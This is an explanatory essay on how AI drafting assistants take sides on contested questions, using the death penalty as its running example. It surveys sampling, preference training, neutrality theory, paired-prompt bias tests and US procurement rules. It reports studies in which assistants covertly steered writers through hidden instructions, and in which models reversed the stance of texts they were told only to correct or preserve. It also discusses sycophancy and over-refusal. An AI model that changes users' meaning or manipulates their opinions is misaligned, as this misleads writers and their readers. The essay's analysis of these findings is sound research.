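# How a drafting assistant should handle contested questions when it cannot stay neutral

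## How a drafting assistant comes to take a side

A drafting assistant is an AI system that completes, drafts or edits text that a person will present as their own. Examples include an email program that suggests the next few words and a chatbot that turns notes into a letter to a newspaper. Most of what people write with these tools is uncontroversial, but some of it addresses contested questions, on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unsettled. A chatbot answering such a question can describe both sides, but a drafting assistant has to produce the next words in the writer's own voice, called the continuation. Those words usually express a stance, meaning a position for, against or somewhere in between.

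If a writer types "The death penalty should" and pauses, nearly any grammatical continuation is a claim about what ought to happen to people convicted of murder.

### Three jobs

An assistant that completes sentences as a person types offers suggestions when the person pauses. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, built one for an experiment in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society. When a writer stopped typing for 750 milliseconds, the editor sent the text to GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. About a second and a half after the pause, a suggestion appeared in grey, so the writer saw an argument without having requested one. The writer could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for another, or keep typing. According to Scientific American, the use of autocomplete tools has grown rapidly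 since that experiment.

When a writer asks for "a letter to the editor about the death penalty", the assistant writes the whole text, including the thesis. An editing request instead comes with a finished draft to polish, shorten or correct for grammar. Changing existing text accounts for two-thirds of all writing tasks, according to a United Nations University summary of how people use ChatGPT, which counts critique and translation along with editing.

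### From probabilities to words

A language model does all three jobs by repeating the same step many times. It takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens at each step.

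As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a model completes "The death penalty should" by choosing a whole phrase in one step, with probabilities of 60 percent for "be abolished", 30 percent for "remain legal" and 10 percent for "be left to each state". Software that always takes the most likely option would show "be abolished" to every writer. Most products instead sample, drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities, and developers adjust the draw with a setting called temperature. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to total 100 percent. A temperature of 1 leaves the split unchanged, while 0.5 makes it roughly 78, 20 and 2. Many systems also drop the least likely options before drawing. A common rule keeps the most likely options until they total 90 percent, so "be left to each state" would never appear.

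These settings affect how often a writer sees a less likely position on capital punishment, although none of them has anything to do with the subject. A writer who is shown one suggestion sees only one stance, even if the probabilities were spread evenly across several.

Each choice also narrows the ones after it. Once the text reads "should be abolished", the likely next word is "because", followed by reasons against executions. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this narrowing with the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. It usually fell as the text grew longer, so a writer who accepts the opening words also accepts much of what follows. Unexpected new context could raise it again, which means a writer can reopen the choice by typing a contrary sentence.

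Milder phrases do not escape the problem, as a few possible continuations show.

| Continuation of "The death penalty should" | What it commits the text to |
|---|---|
| "be abolished" | Opposition without exceptions |
| "remain an option for the worst murders" | Support, within limits |
| "be left to each state" | A view on who decides, which leaves executions in place where they are now legal |
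| "never apply to people with severe mental illness" | One exception, and silence on every other case |
| "be debated more openly" | The premise that the question is still open |

People also dispute whether any wording could be neutral, but the choice among these five at least changes what the writer will appear to think.

### Where the probabilities come from

A model's probabilities come first from the text it was trained on. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training collections behind three openly published models and sorted the documents by political leaning. Only about 5 percent of the documents used in the main round of training took a political side. Among those, there were 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, depending on the collection. Across eight policy issues,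 the stances in the training data correlated very strongly with those the models expressed (r = 0.88), and most of the models already showed this correlation before any later tuning. Eight issues is a small sample and correlation does not prove cause, but before that tuning a model has little besides its training text to get a stance from.

Preference training comes next. Developers show people pairs of responses, record which one they prefer, and fit a scoring model to those choices. They then adjust the language model to produce responses that score well, with a penalty, of strength β, for moving too far from the original model. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what this does when raters disagree. If a share p of raters prefers response y to its rival, the ideal outcome of the training gives y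 a probability of

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β)

where π_ref(y) is the probability that the original model gave it. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the formula raises the raters' preferences to the 10th power or higher. Suppose the original model had no lean between the two responses and 80 percent of raters prefer y. With β at 0.1, the odds of four to one become four to the tenth power, about a million to one, and the trained model produces y 99.9999 percent of the time. By the same formula a narrow 55–45 split would turn into about 88–12.

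This result describes an ideal end point that real training doesn't reach. It also concerns which response raters liked, which may not be the one whose politics they share. Raters might well prefer a cautious paragraph on the death penalty to a forceful one on either side, in which case training would amplify caution. Other work does support the general direction. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) starts from an idealised model that responds exactly as people do, and shows that weighting its responses by human preference, in either direction, moves it away from how people respond. Yang and colleagues found that tuned models had a branching factor (the number of plausible next tokens) two to five times lower than their untuned versions. At the start of a response it could drop from 12 to 1.2, leaving almost no alternative.

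The last influence is the product's own instructions, which the developer adds to the writer's text and the writer normally never sees. Jakesch and colleagues gave their assistant an opinion by inserting a line that asked it to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. This worked until a writer argued strongly for the opposite view, when the assistant's suggestions began to follow the writer's view instead. The researchers then inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. With both in place, 86 percent of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended side. A Science News article, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, describes a later experiment of the same kind, with a case very close to the running example. A participant answering whether the death penalty should be illegal typed "In my view," and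 the assistant, which the researchers had set up to lean one way, completed the sentence by saying the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution.

Those experimenters wanted a slant, but developers can also produce one without any obvious intention to. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) examined a feature on the social network X that uses the Grok model to explain posts to readers. They found that it leaned towards the pro-life side on abortion and traced this to a single guideline in the feature's published instructions, which don't mention abortion.

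### What the writer has already supplied

The writer's own words shape the probabilities too, and how much they settle depends on how much the writer has given away.

If the paragraph above reads "I have opposed executions all my life", "be abolished" is the obvious continuation and "remain legal" would be a mistake. But that sentence doesn't give the writer's reasons, so the assistant may suggest a fluent argument about cost to someone who opposes executions on religious grounds. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with people who had written about social media with an opinionated autocomplete assistant. One who shared the assistant's negative view said they would probably have given a different reason without it.

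Guessing a writer's position from a hint is riskier. A writer who has just described a man cleared by a court after years on death row might next call for abolishing the death penalty, or for DNA testing before any execution. The model uses the hint to assign probabilities to possible continuations, and the software draws a suggestion from them. The screen doesn't show how uncertain that suggestion was, so a 60 percent guess looks the same as a 99 percent one.

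An undecided writer has no stance for the assistant to match, so its suggestion may be the first fully worded position the writer sees. Bhat and colleagues describe people moving from asking what they thought to asking whether they agreed with the suggested sentence, which took less effort.

An assistant can change a writer's position even when it edits a full draft and has the original to compare against. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had language models revise student essays about self-driving cars. One student had concluded that the perks did not outweigh the "persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready. A model told to correct only the grammar reversed the premise, writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", but still concluded that America was not ready. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine models to turn short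 arguments for the death penalty into posts while keeping the user's meaning, and between 11 and 23 percent of the posts argued against it.

### Contested and settled questions

A drafting assistant would serve its users badly if it treated every question as open. It is settled that the Eighth Amendment prohibits cruel and unusual punishment, since the text contains those words. People disagree about whether the death penalty is such a punishment, and whether executions deter murder is a factual question that the evidence has not settled. The sentence in the Science News example joins the settled claim to the contested one so smoothly that a reader could take both for facts.

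People also disagree about which questions are contested. Tsirtsis and colleagues included "acknowledging climate change" in their list of contested topics because the posts they collected came from people on both sides. Among informed people, however, there is very little disagreement about the basic fact of warming. In one of their examples, the writer mocks alarm about melting ice and tags the post as being about a climate hoax. The model's "improved" version states that Arctic ice is thinning and calls for climate action. For anyone who considers the question settled, the edit corrected an error, but it also reversed the writer's meaning, which the model had been instructed to preserve.

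Some of the difficulty comes from the texts themselves, because a single sentence can both state a fact and express a value. Ceron and colleagues point out that a plain description of a country's tax system becomes political with a slight change that makes it about the system's inefficiencies. People who care about the answer to a question also have a reason to fight over whether it is called contested, because that label gives both sides standing, while calling the question settled takes standing away from one.

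### Autonomy and belief drift

Belief drift and changes in the writer's autonomy matter most in judging what an assistant should do. Belief drift is a change in the writer's beliefs caused by using the assistant. Autonomy is the writer's ability to form and express views through their own judgement.

An assistant can change a writer's text without changing the writer's beliefs. A hurried writer may accept "be abolished" and go on supporting executions. Beliefs can also change without any accepted suggestions, as Science News reports movement towards the assistant's position even among people who accepted none. The two therefore need separate measurements. For edits, Tsirtsis and colleagues score the stance of a text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) and subtract the original's score from the edited version's. A half-typed sentence has no finished original, so measuring the effect of autocomplete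 requires a comparison group that writes without help. Jakesch and colleagues had such a group. Independent judges labelled the opinion in each sentence that participants wrote, and a survey after the task asked participants for their own view. Belief drift is the average belief of the assisted writers minus that of the unassisted writers. The researchers avoided asking for people's views before the task because stating a view can commit a person to it. As a result, the method can show drift in a group but not in any single writer.

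Autonomy is harder to measure, so it helps to split it into three parts that researchers can check. Felt control is how much control writers report having had over the text. Actual influence is how much the text or the writer's belief differs from what it would have been without the assistant. Endorsement is whether the writer would still stand behind the text after learning how it was produced.

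Bhat and colleagues showed 19 writers replays of their own sessions, including every suggestion as it had appeared. The writers had felt in charge because they could reject or rewrite anything, but they had no say in which ideas the assistant suggested. One argued that the assistant had not influenced him, since he had rejected some of its suggestions. Another saw in the replay that she had moved away from her original neutral stance, and said she was fine with that. Her answer is not quite an endorsement, because the researchers disclosed only after the interview that the assistant had been arguing for one side.

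Whether the writer endorses the text is also an imperfect test of autonomy, because a writer whose belief has shifted will judge the text by the new belief and may approve of it for that reason. But without a test like this, every influence would count against autonomy, including a good argument from a friend.

### Four strategies

When a draft breaks off at "The death penalty should", an assistant has four broad options. Mirroring means continuing in the stance the writer has stated or seems to hold. Offering several continuations means letting the writer choose among, for example, an abolitionist ending, a supportive one and a qualified one. Abstaining means not supplying the contested part, whether by refusing, steering around it or leaving the writer to finish the sentence. Flagging means supplying the words with a notice that they are slanted or disputed, or that they change the draft's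 stance.

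## Whether a drafted text can be neutral

If an assistant could complete "The death penalty should" without favouring any side, it would not need any of the four strategies. Some developers hold their products to nearly that standard. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) begins by stating that ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue that no AI system can be neutral in the sense of not favouring some political viewpoints over others.

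### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues start with the political spectrum, where moderate views lie between left and right but are still positions that some people hold and others reject. Moving a sentence towards the middle therefore only changes who objects to it. For example, someone who wants every execution stopped and someone who wants more of them would both object to "The death penalty should remain an option for the worst murders".

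Silence has a similar problem, because inaction tends to favour the side that is already stronger. Where executions are legal, an assistant that stops completing a sentence about the death penalty at "should" leaves the law unchallenged, and its silence most disadvantages writers who struggle to put an argument into words. Neutrality also rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not every political outlook ranks highly.

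A developer that thought it had made its assistant neutral could not prove it. Neutral consequences and neutral intentions are both hard to confirm, because nobody can trace all the effects of a sentence or fully know another person's motives. Neutrality is also technically hard to achieve, because training text and human raters carry political leanings into a model, often unintentionally. Even a model that is neutral on average can produce a slanted sentence.

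These arguments are not equally strong for drafting. The spectrum argument seems right for nearly any sentence that contains "should". The inaction argument shows that silence has consequences, but not that an assistant takes a side by staying silent. The checking argument is weaker for drafting than for governments. Comparing assisted writers with unassisted ones, or reading a product's published instructions, can reveal a large tilt, though it will miss small effects and private motives.

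### Procedure, aim and effect

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "neutral", which covers several different demands. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the political philosopher John Rawls separated three kinds of state neutrality. Procedural neutrality means reaching and justifying decisions without relying on any one side's values. Neutrality of aim means that the state does nothing intended to promote one comprehensive doctrine, Rawls's term for a person's whole outlook on what is right and good. Neutrality of effect means that the state's actions do not make one outlook more popular than another. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025), Rawls gave up on neutrality of effect because he thought that institutions such as schools inevitably tilt the social climate and that trying to cancel this out is futile.

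An assistant can be neutral in its aim without being neutral in its effect. Grok's tilt on abortion, which had no obvious intention behind it, may be an example. Belief drift is a failure of neutrality of effect, so judging assistants by it means asking for a kind of neutrality that Rawls thought a state could not achieve. It may be more reasonable to ask this of a company than of a state, because a company can withdraw a suggestion once it learns that the suggestion moves people's opinions, whereas a state can hardly stop running schools.

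The political philosopher Joseph Raz wrote in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". According to Dai and Xiao, he also thought complete neutrality was unattainable in practice, because any serious political morality helps some ways of life and hinders others. If neutrality has degrees, some assistants can be more neutral than others even if none can be completely neutral. An assistant that suggests abolishing the death penalty to 95 percent of undecided writers is further from neutral than one that suggests it to 55 percent.

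### Balanced across users, one-sided for each

An assistant that shows a single continuation can only balance the sides across different people, so suggesting abolition exactly half the time is not necessarily the best approach.

If an assistant suggests "be abolished" to half of all writers and "remain legal" to the other half, its average suggestion scores 0.5, the midpoint of Tsirtsis and colleagues' 0-to-1 scale of stance. But each suggestion is 0.5 away from the midpoint, the largest distance the scale allows. The suggestions are balanced only on average, and each writer sees a fully one-sided sentence.

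Effects on belief can also be hidden when they cancel out in the average. Suppose an assistant suggests each side equally often, and each suggestion moves its writer three points towards the side it supports on a 100-point scale of opinion (the numbers are invented). The average drift is zero, so a comparison of assisted with unassisted writers would find no average difference, although every assisted writer has moved. If the abolitionist suggestion moves writers three points and the other only one, the average drifts one point towards abolition, even though the suggestions are still evenly split.

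Equal numbers of outputs on each side may not be the right target either. If 600 of 1,000 writers oppose the death penalty, 400 support it, and all of them accept whatever a coin-flipping assistant suggests, then 300 opponents will publish a supportive sentence and 200 supporters will publish an abolitionist one. The published texts will split 500–500, with 100 more supportive texts than the writers would have produced unaided. An assistant that matched each writer's own view would preserve the 600–400 split but look biased to anyone counting its outputs.

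Someone who cares mainly about public debate might still accept the coin flip, as long as the two sides' influence cancels out. It is much harder to accept if the concern is autonomy, because a writer nudged towards abolition has still been influenced, even if another writer is nudged the other way.

The other obvious remedy is to give everyone a sentence from the middle. Even if no one objected to moderate positions, the wording would still tilt it. Compare two ways of reporting the same pair of claims:

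- "Supporters say executions deter murder, but opponents point out that courts have condemned innocent people."
- "Opponents say courts have condemned innocent people, but supporters point out that executions deter murder."

In each version the second side gets the last word, and "point out" presents that side's claim as a fact. Replacing both verbs with "say" removes one tilt, but one side still has to come first. Both versions also present deterrence as the case for executions, although many supporters care more about retribution. A bare fact can tilt a text too. In an example from Fisher and colleagues, an assistant is asked how much of a budget should go to schools and avoids the question by stating the current share. Some readers may take this as an endorsement of that share.

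### Even-handedness between sides

People who think neutrality is attainable usually mean a narrower kind of neutrality. Fisher and colleagues allow that neutrality of justification may be possible, at least for people who accept that it rests on values such as tolerance. A political principle is neutral in this sense if the reasons for it do not depend on one idea of the good life being better than another. Applied to drafting, this standard would limit the reasons a developer may have for the words its assistant produces. The developer could justify an abolitionist letter on the grounds that the writer asked for one, but not on the grounds that abolition is right.

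An even-handed assistant helps opposing sides with equal willingness, effort and quality, even if each text it writes is one-sided. A debate coach who trains both teams equally hard is even-handed, although every speech is partisan. Judging whether an assistant is even-handed doesn't require finding a neutral midpoint, because the test is whether each side received comparable help.

People can also reasonably expect a drafting assistant to help them as well as it helps their opponents. A supporter of the death penalty can expect a letter as good as her opponent would get, though not one that no opponent would dispute. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) similarly reasons that a model fails to respect the user's independence if it argues more persuasively for one side or refuses to engage with some arguments.

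Developers check for even-handedness with paired prompts, two requests on the same topic from opposing sides. In one of Anthropic's pairs, according to eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, one prompt asks the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, and the other asks it to argue that the act weakens healthcare.

A pair for the running example might be "Write a letter to the editor arguing that the death penalty should be abolished" and the same request with "kept" in place of "abolished". Suppose the first request produces three developed paragraphs with evidence. The second produces four short bullet points and a closing reminder that courts have convicted innocent people. Anthropic's test would grade these letters on three questions:

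- Even-handedness asks whether both letters are helpful and similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. This pair fails.
- Opposing perspectives asks whether a letter acknowledges the other side. The second letter does and the first does not.
- Refusals asks whether the model declined to help. It wrote both letters, so there are none.

Anthropic ran 1,350 such pairs, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays and stories. Its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the results. On even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. The top four scores are too close to rank, and not all models were tested under the same conditions, since some ran with their usual hidden instructions and others without any.

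A month earlier, OpenAI tested its models on about 500 questions covering 100 topics, with each topic phrased in five ways that ranged from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A model scored each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI found little bias on neutral or mildly slanted questions and a moderate amount on charged ones. Charged liberal questions affected its models most. GPT-5 scored about 30 percent lower than its predecessors, whose worst average was 0.138.

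OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Because that total includes responses with no political content, the figure mostly reflects how seldom people ask slanted political questions. It is even less informative about drafting, because OpenAI counts selective coverage as bias only if the user did not ask for one side, and a user who requests a letter to the editor usually asks for one side.

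### What paired prompts miss

A paired test needs two opposing requests, but "The death penalty should" has no opposite. An undecided writer who types those words hasn't asked for either side, and a model that writes excellent letters for both sides could still always complete the sentence with "be abolished". A test of such openings can only measure how often each stance appears, which brings back the problems of balance on average. IssueBench, a set of writing requests built to measure which stance assistants put into drafts, comes closer to this situation.

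An assistant can also treat both sides equally while serving both poorly. If two letters arguing opposite sides of the death penalty are both full of concessions, the pair may pass a test of even-handedness although neither writer got the letter they asked for. Adding the other side's points to a text that should argue one side is called hedging. Anthropic's second measure, the share of responses that acknowledge opposing views, tracks something close to hedging. It was 46 percent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 35 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A high figure is probably welcome in analyses of the evidence, but in persuasive letters it may mean that the assistant has weakened the writer's case.

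The headline score doesn't show whether the failures, about 68 of 1,350 pairs (5%), all favoured one party or were split between the two. It also gives every topic equal weight, however much people care about it, and covers mostly American politics. Each test prompt gets a single response, while a person drafting a letter may go through a dozen suggestions and edits. Anthropic lists most of these limits and adds that a test comparing only length would miss one response using more persuasive language than the other.

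Graders disagree as well. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for human graders in a similar exercise. The two models differed most over Llama 4, so its low score depends partly on the choice of grader. Graders that agree can also make the same mistake. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes pairs that GPT-5 passed even though one response only looked helpful and never engaged with the request.

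### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The US government now requires a version of neutrality in the AI it buys. President Trump signed an executive order on "woke AI" in July 2025. That December, the White House budget director told agencies to apply it by including two principles in new contracts for language models (Vought, 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*). Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user's prompt calls for them or the user can readily see them.

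The second principle is mainly about what Rawls calls neutrality of aim. A model may write a speech defending the death penalty if an official asks for one, because the official has requested that judgment. If a model completes an official's half-typed sentence with "be abolished" because of its training text, the developer has arguably not broken the rule, since nobody intentionally added that judgment. Vought does let agencies ask vendors for more evidence, including the model's hidden instructions and the results of tests with prompt pairs.

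Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) set out both principles in a letter on procurement that May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's buying, took longer and revised its proposed clause along the way. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the first two drafts. The March draft asked contractors to make commercial efforts to comply with the principles. The June draft required them to ensure compliance, but exempted language models embedded in common products such as word processors.

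The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026 and reversed both decisions. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared, along with the ban on building in partisan judgments. Contractors must instead make reasonable efforts to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity when a user seeks facts or analysis. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists document and productivity tools among the products covered if the language model is a material feature. Drafting assistants sold to the government therefore come under the clause.

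The government also kept the right to test models for bias and for "unsolicited ideological content". An abolitionist ending suggested while an official is still typing could fit that description even if the developer intended no bias. Testing for such content may therefore cover default stances that a ban on intentional bias does not, though much depends on how the government designs the tests.

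The GSA clause didn't end the earlier policy. Vought's memo stays in force until December 2027 unless his office decides otherwise. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon issued procurement guidance in October 2026 supporting both principles.

### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues argue that full neutrality is impossible, but they follow Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree. They propose eight ways to approximate it and compare them on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness to all viewpoints and user agency, meaning the user's control over what information they get.

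| Approximation | Formal definition | What it requires | Qualities it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | M(x) = ∅ | The output has no content | Usefulness, user agency |
| Avoidance | dist(M(x), y*) > k | The output stays at least a distance k in meaning from a direct answer, y* | Clarity, user agency |
| Reasonable pluralism | M(x) = {y₁, …, yₘ} | The output contains all m reasonable viewpoints | Safety, clarity |
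| Output transparency | M(x) = {yᵢ, b(i)} | A biased output yᵢ comes with a description of its bias, b(i) | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | M(x, K) ≈ M(x, L) | Outputs stay about the same whatever the background information, K or L, about the user or topic | User agency |
| Reflective neutrality | For every user Uⱼ, use Mⱼ | Each user gets a system that shares their bias, j | Safety, fairness |
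| System transparency | Mᵢ with B(i) | A biased system comes with a description of its bias, B(i) | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Var(M₁(x), …, Mₙ(x)) > k | The outputs of all available systems vary by more than k | Safety, clarity |

Five of these correspond to the four strategies for drafting. Mirroring is a form of reflective neutrality, and offering several continuations is a form of reasonable pluralism. Abstaining covers both refusal and avoidance, and flagging is output transparency. The other three describe how a whole system behaves or how several systems differ, so an assistant can't use them to decide how to finish a particular sentence.

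None of the eight approaches has all five qualities. Refusal is clear and safe, but it frustrates people and can keep useful information from them. Refusing only one side's requests also makes the whole system biased. Pluralism informs people best, but it makes answers long and leads to arguments over which views count as reasonable. Labels help users interpret a slanted text but may not stop it from influencing them. Uniform neutrality lacks only user agency in this comparison, because it gives everyone the same generic response. That is a serious drawback in drafting, where the text is supposed to be the writer's own.

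The definitions are less strict than they appear. An irrelevant sentence counts as avoidance because it is far from a direct answer, even if it is unhelpful. Variance among systems doesn't guarantee balance, since a market with only mildly and strongly abolitionist assistants would also have variance. Fisher and colleagues note that most current models lean liberal and that a balanced range of systems does not yet exist.

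Some of the definitions also conflict. If the background information includes a user's politics, uniform neutrality requires the assistant to ignore that information, while reflective neutrality requires the assistant to act on it. Dai and Xiao think researchers should keep conflicting measures like these, because each captures something that some people mean by neutrality, and dropping one would leave those people's view out of the evaluation. This is sensible advice for testing an assistant, but it doesn't help the assistant decide which words to write.

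Fisher and colleagues then examined how models from 2024 and early 2025 answered political questions. On matters of opinion, GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99.3 percent of its answers, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in about 21 percent. The same models might behave differently when asked to write a letter. GPT-4o also sorted all the answers into categories, and human checkers agreed with its choices 75 percent of the time on average.

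### When balance misstates the evidence

The same experiment included questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Fisher and colleagues thought these questions needed no balancing, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints in 68.8 percent of its answers. The figure is unreliable because human checkers agreed with GPT-4o's labels only half the time on these questions, but it illustrates a common objection to balance. Presenting two sides as equals can mislead people when one has much less to support it, a fault known as false balance. Fisher and colleagues add that the quality of available information may differ between political viewpoints, in which case equal treatment could mean including misinformation.

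Testing for bias with paired prompts can reward an assistant for inventing evidence. For example, a test might ask for one letter arguing that American courts have sentenced innocent people to death and another arguing that they never have. Courts have cleared people on death row, so an honest assistant cannot make the second letter as strong as the first. A grader who expects similarly strong evidence in both letters could mark the honest pair as biased and pass a pair in which the assistant invented support for the second.

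The usual reply is that balance was meant only for contested questions. Anthropic asks Claude to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and OpenAI penalises selective coverage only where several legitimate viewpoints exist. The federal principles likewise pair neutrality with truthfulness.

This answers the objection in clear cases. In the rest, people still disagree about which questions are contested, and also about which viewpoints are legitimate. Fisher and colleagues note that Rawls deliberately left the word "reasonable" vague. They sketch a decision tree for choosing among their approximations, and use it to class "Should we have slavery?" as a question with little or no real debate. They admit that "Is climate change caused by human activity?" is harder to place, because people would answer the tree's questions about it differently.

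It helps to require a drafting assistant to give each side equal effort and honesty, without requiring the letters to be equally strong. Whether executions deter murder remains unsettled, so a letter defending the death penalty should not state deterrence as a proven fact. It can call deterrence plausible, or argue from retribution, which does not depend on crime figures. By the same standard, a letter for abolition should not claim that research has proved executions useless.

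## The case for writing what the user thinks

An honest letter can still take a side, and defenders of mirroring think it should be the writer's own. If a writer stops typing at "The death penalty should", the assistant should suggest "be abolished" if she opposes executions and "remain legal" if she supports them.

### The ghostwriter and the advocate

The main argument is that the letter is the writer's speech. She signs it, the newspaper prints it under her name, and her neighbours argue with her about it. Ghostwriters work on the same understanding. A speechwriter who supports the death penalty can write for a governor who opposes it, but he does his job badly if he adds a line in favour of the death penalty, even if he is right about it.

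Comparing the assistant to a lawyer justifies more help than comparing it to a ghostwriter. A ghostwriter finds words for what the client already thinks, while a lawyer also looks for arguments the client has missed. An assistant acting as a lawyer would could add a point about wrongful convictions to a letter against the death penalty that mentions only cost. But courts tolerate one-sided argument because the other side has a lawyer too and a judge hears both. A letters page has at most an editor, so the comparison holds only if supporters of the death penalty can get equally good help. The comparison is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the text is the writer's speech, since some of the reasons in it are new to her.

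Defenders also argue that an assistant that resists a stated view replaces the writer's judgement with its own. If a writer asks for better prose and the assistant changes "must be abolished" to "deserves another look", it has weakened her opinion. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI gives autonomy and intellectual freedom as reasons for having its models follow instructions rather than the company's own idea of what is good.

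Fisher and colleagues say mirroring also benefits developers, who can fit the tilt to each user instead of giving everyone the same one. They cite research showing that people prefer models that reinforce their views. The popularity of mirroring is therefore weak evidence that it respects autonomy, because flattery would be popular too.

An assistant can write what the user thinks without flattering her. Flattery is a form of sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with the user when the merits don't warrant it. An assistant can write the abolitionist letter and still answer honestly if the writer asks whether her argument is any good.

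### Whether writing a view endorses it

Critics object that when an assistant argues for abolition, both it and its developer endorse abolition. The usual reply is that a text expresses the view of the person who presents it. Under the American Bar Association's model rules of professional conduct, a lawyer does not endorse a client's political or moral views by representing that client. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, similarly applies its honesty rules to what the model sincerely asserts, so arguing a side at a user's request does not count as lying. An assistant may also argue for abolition for one user and against it for another, and it can hardly be endorsing both.

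This reply works only if somebody asked for the view. If an undecided writer pauses after "should" and the assistant suggests "be abolished", the view came from the assistant. The reply also doesn't remove responsibility for harm. A speechwriter who knowingly drafts a lie shares the blame for it, even if he doesn't endorse it.

### The therapist comparison

Fisher and colleagues call mirroring across a whole system "reflective neutrality". They took the name from reflective phrasing in therapy, in which a therapist repeats a patient's thought to stay neutral and help understanding. A patient might say, "I can't forgive the man who killed my brother," and the therapist might answer, "Forgiving him feels impossible." The therapist has taken no position on whether the man deserves forgiveness. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2020 review of "reflective practice" in counselling for this technique,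 but that term usually means counsellors examining their own work.

The comparison to a therapist shows how someone can repeat a view without promoting it, but it fits drafting poorly. A therapist speaks to the patient, who can say "No, that isn't it" right away, while the assistant's words are meant for newspaper readers. The assistant also usually adds to what the user said. A therapist who turned "I can't forgive him" into "Justice demands his death" would have made a serious mistake, yet an assistant makes changes that large when it turns a few notes into a finished letter.

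### A stance the writer has stated

The case for mirroring depends heavily on how the developer finds out which way a user leans, which the formal definition of reflective neutrality doesn't cover. The user can state her stance, or the assistant can infer it from the draft, a stored profile, or demographic cues.

A writer states a stance when she types "Write a letter arguing that the death penalty should be abolished". The software puts that sentence into the model's context, the text from which the model computes its probabilities, so abolitionist continuations become more likely. A standing instruction in the product's settings works the same way, except that the software adds it to every request.

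The ghostwriter argument applies fully here, and most of what can go wrong is poor execution. The model may follow the instruction only partly. When Fisher and colleagues added a left- or right-leaning viewpoint to their political questions, GPT-4o still gave several viewpoints in about 16 percent of its answers. The model may also go beyond the instruction and have an opponent of executions denounce life sentences as well. Standing instructions can stop fitting the user's task, too. A law student who told the assistant in March that she opposes the death penalty may have to defend it in a practice trial in October.

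### A stance inferred from the draft

An assistant that completes sentences often has only the text before the cursor to work from, with no instruction. That text already shapes the model's probabilities, so the assistant needs no extra software to infer a stance.

A woman opens a letter by quoting her senator: "Some murders are so cruel that only death is a just answer." She adds that the senator has repeated this line for ten years, types "The death penalty should" and pauses. She plans to spend the rest of the letter rebutting the line.

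Suppose that writers divide evenly on the death penalty, and that 60 percent of supporters and 20 percent of opponents would open with a quotation like this one (the numbers are invented). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

P(support | quotation) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.75

A language model doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, but it learns similar regularities from its training text. If the assistant always shows the most likely continuation, it will suggest "remain legal". Of 1,000 writers, 400 would open this way, and 100 of those would see a suggestion that contradicts their view. All 100 are opponents of the death penalty who quote the other side before answering it.

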